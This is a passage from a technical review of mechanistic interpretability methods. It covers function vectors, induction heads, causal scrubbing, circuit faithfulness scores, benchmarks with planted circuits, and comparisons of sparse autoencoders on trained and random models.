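A further experiment gives better evidence that an operation can be decodable without being transferable. In problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly separates plus from minus. Adding it while the model wrote its answer never produced the other operation's result in 32 attempts each way, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 10.9%. A second form, $(a \pm b) + c$, gave the same result. But in the multiplication problems, trying to switch the operation one of the two ways hardly affected the output at all, and no control showed that any vector added at that layer could switch the operation.

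### Function vectors

Some internal states do transfer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts containing examples of a task, such as words and their opposites, and averaged each head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the correct answer gained. Lasnier and colleagues used the same kind of test to find translation heads. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the largest effects across tasks, and $\bar a_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, the function vector for the task is

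$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t$$

In the 28-layer model GPT-J, adding the vector from only ten heads to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These averages count only questions that the model gets right when it sees ten examples. The vector for opposites worked even in the sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where it raised the share of completions containing the opposite of x from 2.4% to 52.7%.

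Quirke used a function vector as a positive control, to check that the transfer method can detect a portable state. In Qwen, the vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on comparison prompts that left the relation open, but success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite relation. The head tests resembled the second case, because every target prompt named its own operation. A head's failure in those tests may therefore come from the method, since a state known to be portable also failed under similar conditions.

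A second positive control did test overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer from three different random starting weights (seeds) to add and subtract numbers and give the last digit. All three models learned the task, but only one kept the operation in a compact form in its residual stream. In that model, adding the average difference between the two operations to the residual stream switched the answer in up to 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random vector. This shows that the method can override an explicit instruction if there is a compact state to change. But the result comes from one seed of a toy model, and the intervention changed the residual stream rather than a head's output, so the negative results in the large models don't show that those models lack a portable state.

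Larger interventions can override instructions in real language models. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model examples of one task, such as giving the last item of a list. They then replaced the whole residual stream at the last token in an intermediate layer with one from a different task, such as giving the first item. In three such conflicts, the model performed the second task 77%, 78% and 95% of the time.

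Replacing the whole stream replaces everything the earlier heads wrote at that position, whereas patching one head leaves the others' output in place. Suppose four heads read the word "smallest" and each adds one point to the score for the smallest number. Patching one of them with its output for "largest" leaves the smallest number ahead 3 to 1, so the answer stays the same. Self-repair in later layers could reduce the effect further. But the score for the largest number should still rise more than in the controls. Redundancy therefore explains an unchanged answer better than it explains a change of 0.001 nats.

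### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Head rankings depend on the test even when researchers study the same ability. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in it. These heads continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

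In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that make up function vectors in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For the function-vector score, they used the shuffled-examples test. The top 2% of heads by each score had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since the top heads by one score typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by the other.

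This relationship had confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing induction heads seemed to harm in-context learning, but some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of harm.

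The result reverses under another definition of in-context learning, so which group of heads drives it depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on new questions after ten examples, while the 2022 work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By the 2022 measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

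A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, many future function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

The way a prompt presents a task affects which heads a test selects. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, ranked heads twice for the same tasks, once using examples and once using written instructions. The two top-20 lists shared only 4 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B.

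### Is transfer a fair demand?

A transfer test is fair if it tries to move the information the head is thought to carry. Bair and colleagues' method selected heads 16.21 and 15.13 in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had found to attend to the first and second numbers in a calculation. Removing both lowers accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 35 points. If head 16.21 fetches the first number, copying its output into another problem should transfer that number and not the operation. The head would then fail Quirke's test even though it works as described.

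*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a test that does target the proposed content. To answer what month comes three months after November, Llama seems to add 3 and 11, then convert 14 into February. The researchers copied the activations for a sum such as 5 + 9 into a question about months, so that the model would convert the copied sum into a month. They also patched in the other direction, from questions about months or hours into plain addition. This worked most consistently at layer 18 for months and was already quite effective at layer 16 for hours. So in one model, a result in time arithmetic can be moved from one question to another, even though no head in Quirke's tests transferred the operation.

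Some tasks may have no single state that can be copied from one prompt to another. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that copying the state at one position let a model answer knowledge questions without useful examples, but left it near chance (50%) when sorting items into two categories. The model could sort the items when it saw real examples, so the failed transfer from one position didn't mean it hadn't learned the rule. Position also matters for function vectors. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective vectors came mostly from the colon just before an answer. Patching only a few positions may miss the relevant one, while patching the whole prompt may also transfer its general context.

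The target prompt matters too. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the heads that Todd and colleagues' test selects with heads whose outputs are similar for the same concept in different formats and languages. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads from each group do not overlap. They summed each group's outputs into a vector for "opposite" and added it to prompts that mixed examples of opposites with French translations. For one prompt ending in "salty", the unaltered model gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%.

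| Format the vector came from | Gain for "sweet", function vector | Gain for "sweet", format-independent heads |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | 56 points | 49 points |
| Multiple choice | Not among the top five gains | 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket, because answers in that format begin with one. The format-independent heads worked from either format, but had little effect in prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests rather than start one, so a test that used only prompts without examples would miss their function. Testing only on matching formats would miss the function vector's dependence on format.

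A head can also have opposite effects in different tasks. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found six heads in Pythia-410M that oppose the correct answer when the model must infer a rule about pairs of numbers. Removing them raised the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.29 nats. When the task was to give a word's opposite, removing the same six heads lowered the correct word's score by 1.56. Removing them slightly raised the correct score for capital cities, so the loss on opposites was not general damage to word tasks. But the number task is a weak basis for naming the heads, since the intact model chose the right one of two labels only 54.6% of the time.

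A single head can also perform unrelated functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two tasks. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and helps predict the strings of random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10. Copying its output from a web address into a sentence about Mary and John would probably not help the model name Mary, even if all three descriptions of the head are correct.

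## Testing whole circuits, and checking the tests where the mechanism is known

A correct description of one attention head leaves most of a behaviour unexplained, so researchers often propose a whole circuit, such as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues connected to the indirect-object task. A circuit hypothesis names the parts that produce a behaviour and implies that the rest of the model doesn't matter for it. To test this, researchers replace the activations that supposedly don't matter and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Some have also trained models to contain a known circuit, to find out how reliable such tests are.

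### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a strict version of this test. The researcher writes the hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph shows the model's computation, divided into components, and the other shows a simpler calculation that people can understand. The mapping links each step of the simpler calculation to the component that supposedly performs it. Under the hypothesis, any component without a counterpart is irrelevant.

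Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If that is right, A's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent, because the first number exceeds 3 in both. So if we run the model on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4), the answer should stay the same.

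Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, starting at the output and working backwards. For the input (5, 6, 7), one set of random choices could be:

| Component | What the replacement input must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The same answer as (5, 6, 7), which is yes | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The same result as (8, 0, 4) for the first number, which is yes | (4, 9, 1) |
| B | The same result as (8, 0, 4) for the second number, which is no | (7, 2, 6) |
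| C | No requirement | (1, 1, 9) |

D now receives a "yes" from A, a "no" from B and something unrelated from C, so it should still output "yes". The researcher then goes back one more step. A supposedly depends only on the first number, so the researcher takes its second and third numbers from yet another input. The researcher repeats this with many random choices and measures average performance. If performance drops, some of the replacements were not equivalent.

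### The bracket classifier

The Redwood researchers applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It has three layers with two heads each and is almost always right. A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing brackets and never closes a bracket that isn't open. For example, "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. The hypothesis made three claims:

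1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read their information from the first bracket's position, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening brackets.
3. Head 2.1 reads from every position whether the depth is negative there.

The score places the scrubbed model's loss between the loss of the intact model (100%) and the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the inputs (0%):

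$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The intact loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30. With all three claims, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, which gives (4.30 − 1.22)/4.30, or 72%.

| Claims tested | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more opportunities to fail. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in a single run.

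The 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because shuffling produces confident wrong answers. These have a much higher loss than an uncertain guess, so even a poor hypothesis can score well above zero. With all three claims, the scrubbed model classified 82% of sequences correctly, but always answering "unbalanced" would have scored about 74%, since only about 26% of the sequences were balanced.

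The method is better at comparing hypotheses than at grading a single one. In a two-layer language model, the simple account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance. An expanded account, which let information travel along several additional paths, recovered 86%.

### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

A hypothesis can score well because the mechanisms it omits cancel out. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the right answer's lead, a second adds 2 and a third subtracts 2, so the lead is 3. A researcher has found only the first. Scrubbing replaces the other two mechanisms' activations with ones from unrelated inputs, whose effects on this answer average zero. The lead is still about 3, so the hypothesis seems complete despite missing two mechanisms. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit as a real example of a mechanism that subtracts. A researcher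 who ignores them can overestimate how much the name movers explain.

Scrubbing can also remove harmful noise. If two components always add the same random error of +1 or −1, the total error is +2 or −2. If scrubbing draws the two components from different inputs, their errors cancel half the time, and the model may do better than it should. In the bracket classifier, a more specific version of claim 3 scored 84% and the less specific version scored 77%, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

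Two features that always occur together allow exactly the same replacements, so scrubbing can't distinguish them, just as you can't tell a doctor neuron from a male neuron using training text in which every doctor is male. Even an imperfect match can be hard to notice. When the researchers left out the check for an opening bracket at the start, claim 1 described two of its three heads incorrectly but still scored 88%.

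The researchers suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most, which would expose mechanisms the hypothesis had missed. One of them later said of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by how useful they are for practical tasks, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

### Faithfulness and automated discovery

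Most circuit research tests a weaker claim, that a certain set of connections is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers keep those connections, replace the signals on all the others and compare the output with the intact model's. If $S$ is the circuit and $a$ is the type of replacement, a common faithfulness score is

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

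Here $p_M$ is the intact model's output distribution on prompt $x$ and $p_{S,a}$ is the circuit's. A perfect score is 0, and a circuit whose output is 0.1 nats away from the model's on average scores −0.1. The score doesn't depend on what any component computes, so nobody needs to label the components' functions to calculate it.

Scoring a circuit by how well it approximates the model gives little reason to leave out connections that do nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model. Fair comparisons therefore use circuits of equal size.

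A model with $n$ connections has $2^n$ possible circuits, so researchers use automated searches. Four common ones are:

- **ACDC** patches one connection at a time and permanently removes it if the output hardly changes.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all these effects from gradients instead of testing each connection.
- **EAP-IG** averages the gradient over several steps between the original and replacement inputs.
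- **Edge-SP** gives every connection an adjustable strength, then uses gradient descent to match the model's output with as few connections as possible.

EAP multiplies the change in an activation by the slope at its original value. If an activation $h$ contributes $h^2$ to the output, raising it from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so EAP estimates 2 × 2 = 4. Using the average slope between 1 and 3, which is 4, gives the correct 2 × 4 = 8. All four methods select connections by measuring or estimating how much an intervention changes the output. If the wrong connections score highest on that measure, a more efficient search will still select them.

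### Models with planted circuits

To check whether these methods find the right connections, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. Most of the circuits came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Tracr's own models are easy to recognize as artificial because most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking models to carry out the same programs, with three requirements:

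- The model must give the right answer.
- If the researchers replace a value in the program and the activation of the component assigned to it, both with values from another input, the program and the model must still agree.
- If they replace the activation of a component without an assigned role, the output must not change.

Without the third requirement, supposedly idle components often contributed to the answer.

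When the true circuit is known, we can check whether a search method ranks that circuit's connections above the others. In 16 of these models, ACDC clearly did better than a method that selects whole components, although earlier comparisons on human-identified circuits had found little difference between the two. EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The methods may rank differently on ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their models, which could put gradient methods such as EAP at a disadvantage. A method that fails for that reason might still work on a model without such small gradients, although the researchers call the benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't succeed on large ones.

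A method that succeeds on the benchmark may still fail on real models. Each benchmark model performs only one task, and was trained so that changing the activations of unassigned components wouldn't affect the answer. This excludes much of what makes real circuits hard to find, such as backup heads outside the proposed circuit. The evidence for the planted circuits also depends on the type of ablation. Setting unassigned components to zero did affect the output, so the researchers say their circuits may not be entirely correct.

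### When faithfulness prefers the other circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench models, plus ordinarily trained models on four tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a year so that it comes after a given one (Greater-Than), completing a Python docstring, and predicting the letters of an acronym. Earlier research had found circuits for all four tasks, ranging from 8 attention heads to 963 connections.

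They first made alternative circuits without any search algorithm. They replaced some components or connections in the known circuit with the same number from outside it, so every alternative was the same size as the original. The changes ranged from a single replacement to 75% of the circuit.

For each circuit, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts and a behavioural score $Q$ on another 100. $Q$ is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model when the excluded connections carry signals from other prompts (resampling). For Greater-Than, it is the share of valid completions. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

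$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

The table shows how often this happened between two edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was no more accurate than tossing a coin. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit scored on average 25.5 points lower in $Q$ than the other.

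Geng and colleagues then ran the four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the four tasks in ordinary models, the rates were:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
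| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The last column shows the average loss over the misranked pairs. Two other faithfulness scores, based on differences between logits and between probabilities, gave similar overall error rates under resampling, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

### Is the rejected circuit really better?

Most of the errors under resampling are small. In tasks with one answer per prompt, $Q$ averages 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so one changed answer moves it by a third of a point. The average losses in the last column therefore correspond to about three to six answers out of 300. Differences this small could easily reverse with another set of prompts. Of the roughly 50,500 pairs of edited circuits across the four tasks, resampling misranked 2,879, but only 333 (0.7% of all pairs) by five points or more. Zero ablation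 misranked 10,607 (21%) by that much. The results are strong evidence against choosing circuits by zero ablation and much weaker evidence against resampling.

Part of this contrast arises because $Q$ always uses resampling, which favors a faithfulness score that also uses resampling. If we measured $Q$ with zeros, the zero-ablation score would probably agree with it more often. The 53.4% figure shows that circuits that do well with one kind of replacement can do badly with another, but it doesn't establish which kind better reflects the circuit's role in the intact model.

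$Q$ also depends only on the top answer, while KL divergence compares whole distributions. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 is only 0.007 nats away but chooses the other answer. A second circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 chooses the same answer as the model but is 0.69 nats away. If the two circuits typically behaved this way, Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, although the first circuit matches the model's output much better. They acknowledge that the two measures can disagree when two answers are almost equally likely.

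Agreement in behaviour also doesn't show that a circuit is the model's mechanism, as Geng and colleagues state. In their results for one InterpBench model, the planted circuit scored 97.3% in $Q$, while the circuits found by EAP-IG averaged 99.8%. By the study's own criterion, most of the searches found a circuit that scored higher than the real mechanism. Some connections in the planted circuit may do nothing, so a circuit without them could still be correct. A more direct test would check whether the circuit that retains more of the planted connections that matter also scores higher on faithfulness.

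### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The retained components still depend on signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals may harm one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point in $Q$ and that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, using the same connections for both circuits wherever those connections were excluded.

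For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This shows that a circuit's rank depends on signals that supposedly don't belong to it, but it is weaker evidence that restoring the context corrects the ranking. Only one of 50 attempts had to succeed. If each selection had just a 10% chance of reversing a pair, at least one of 50 independent selections would do so 99.5% of the time. Checking the second set of prompts rules out selections that worked only on particular prompts, but not ones that favoured the better circuit by chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help, because if restoring signals reversed those just as easily, the 96 cases would show only that the rankings are fragile.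 The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues use the procedure only as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own.

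Each circuit also had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1 and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.7. Both interpretations can be valid if the later neurons have interpretations that fit each one.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so testing by intervention also failed to show which algorithm the network used.

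As the XOR network's hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out wrong interpretations. Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that a language model's many tasks may rule out more interpretations. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so we don't know how many interpretations would remain.

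Whether it matters that several explanations fit equally well depends on what the explanation is for. They may all be equally useful for predicting what a model will do. But if a researcher claims that a particular neuron computes AND, an equally good explanation in which it computes OR is a serious objection.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

The result of a search also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, it often exceeded the mean.

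Some of this variation may be real, because a connection may matter more for some prompts than for others. The average can still be precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search applies a cutoff to these averages to decide which connections belong to the circuit. If many scores are near the cutoff, small errors will change which connections are included.

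Méloux, Portet and Peyrard drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, so two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.799.

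The search settings can matter even more. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so they seem about equally good, but they share only three connections (an overlap of 0.086).

Some of the circuits matched the full model too poorly to be good evidence about stability. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Different searches may find different bad circuits even if there is a single good one. Méloux and colleagues also note that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally valid, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 after repeating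 the search on at least 100 samples.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

A faithfulness test usually replaces everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide parts that matter. Suppose that, outside the circuit, part A adds 2 to an answer's score and part B subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing only A lowers the score by 2. This case is the reverse of the earlier example of two redundant heads, where removing either head did no harm but removing both did. A test that removes the parts outside the circuit in every combination would detect both cases.

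Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this a requirement of their method. They work mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. Instead of starting with heads or neurons, they split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

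Here $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is the part of the original matrix that the pieces fail to reproduce. When every strength $m$ is 1, the sum equals the original matrix. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from $g_c$ = 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A fully necessary piece must keep a strength of 1, while an unnecessary one can have any strength from 0 to 1. $\Delta$ is always treated as unnecessary.

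Training favours pieces whose strengths can vary in any permitted combination with little change to the output, and it favours having as few necessary pieces as possible. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues tried random ones and used gradients to search for the most damaging ones.

On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary to some degree at each token. The intact model's loss was 2.71. Giving the unneeded pieces random strengths raised it to 2.84, and removing them all raised it to 2.94. The increase to 2.94 is substantial, since the model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training computation.

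The requirement does not hold against a determined search. The KL divergence from the intact model depends on how many steps the search for damaging combinations takes:

| Search steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67 nats, so the most damaging combinations destroy most of the model's behaviour even though they alter only supposedly unneeded pieces.

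Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. A simple calculation shows why it may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 9,000 unneeded pieces each change an answer's score by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together they have no effect, and removing a random selection changes the score very little. But a search that removes exactly the 4,500 downward pieces raises the score by 4.5. The damage then comes from many negligible effects that normally cancel, not from an important mechanism that the decomposition missed. There is also no agreed point at which to stop searching. A short search may miss real pairs like A and B, while a long one may find combinations that reveal little about how the model normally works.

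## Comparing findings with random networks and random groups of components

A planted circuit tests whether a method can find a mechanism that exists. Researchers also need to know what the method produces when there is nothing to find. If it gives an equally convincing result for a network that has learned nothing, its result for the trained model is not evidence that the model learned anything.

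*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. The researcher scores the explanation that a method gives for the trained model, then repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomized models. If $k$ of them score at least as high, the p-value is

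$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 19 randomized models scores as high as the trained model, p is 1/20, or 0.05. A low p-value shows that random networks seldom score that high. It doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because a wrong explanation of a trained model could also beat chance.

Researchers can randomize different things, and each choice tests a different claim.

| What is random | What stays the same | What an equally strong result would mean |
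|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Architecture, text and method of analysis | The finding doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| A direction or subspace | The trained model and the size of the change | Any change of that size would have the effect |
| A set of components | The trained model, the number of components and sometimes their layers | Removing any such set would have the effect |
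| Part of the analysis tool | The trained model and its activations | The finding doesn't depend on what that part of the tool learned |

Random directions were the control for subtracting joint terms and for erasing what a probe reads. The cases below mostly use the other three.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to split a model's activations into simpler parts. It rests on the idea of superposition, which is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

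$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder determines how active each latent $z_j$ is, and the decoder stores a direction $d_j$ for each latent. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most latents at zero. For example, an SAE with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can write the activation (3, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), using one latent instead of two.

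Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, except that one kept the trained embeddings. As a negative control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

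A separate language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a short explanation. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. The latent's score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well in many settings. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

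### Why an untrained model can look interpretable

One explanation, which the noise control suggests, is that an untrained network still gives each word a consistent starting vector. Most words are rare, so an SAE can assign one latent to a single word. In Pythia-6.9B before training, one latent in layer 12 responds to "trainers" and one in layer 4 responds to "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, even though the model hasn't learned what the words mean.

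Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. Suppose the activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse $z$ is unchanged, but the SAE has new directions to learn. Real layers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a random MLP. Its outputs had a fairly sparse structure even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. So random networks may create some of the structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

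The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activate each latent, measured by entropy (zero for a latent that responds only to "trainers"). Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but not in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained model, because the noise control had it too. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had high interpretability scores.

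### Measures that separate trained from random models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) responded to these findings in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. They trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model's training and compared them on several measures.

| Measure | What it tests | Score on the trained model, relative to the random one |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe when a latent is active? | Slightly higher |
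| Sparse probing | Can one or a few latents predict a labeled concept, such as a profession? | Clearly higher |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does removing latents for gender make a biased classifier better at recognizing professions? | Clearly higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing latents for one class harm only that class's probe? | Lower |

They caution against reading much into the last result, because targeted probe perturbation measures changes in a probe's accuracy, and the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

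Sparse probing has a similar problem. A probe on the residual stream, without any SAE, was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The SAE may therefore do better on the trained model partly because that model's activations already contain more information about the label. The 84% is high for a model that has learned nothing, probably because individual words often indicate the label. For example, a biography that mentions patients is more likely to describe a nurse than a professor.

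The measures that best separate the models test for information that the identity of a single word doesn't provide, such as a concept that people express in many different words. A latent can score well on how easy it is to describe without capturing such information.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In their main experiments, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each SAE had about 74,000 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

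- **Frozen decoder:** the directions $d_j$ are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The restricted versions nearly matched the trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the editing test, researchers swap latents to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

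No single restricted version achieved all these scores. The table gives averages over three training runs, using the better method of choosing random starting values for each version. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

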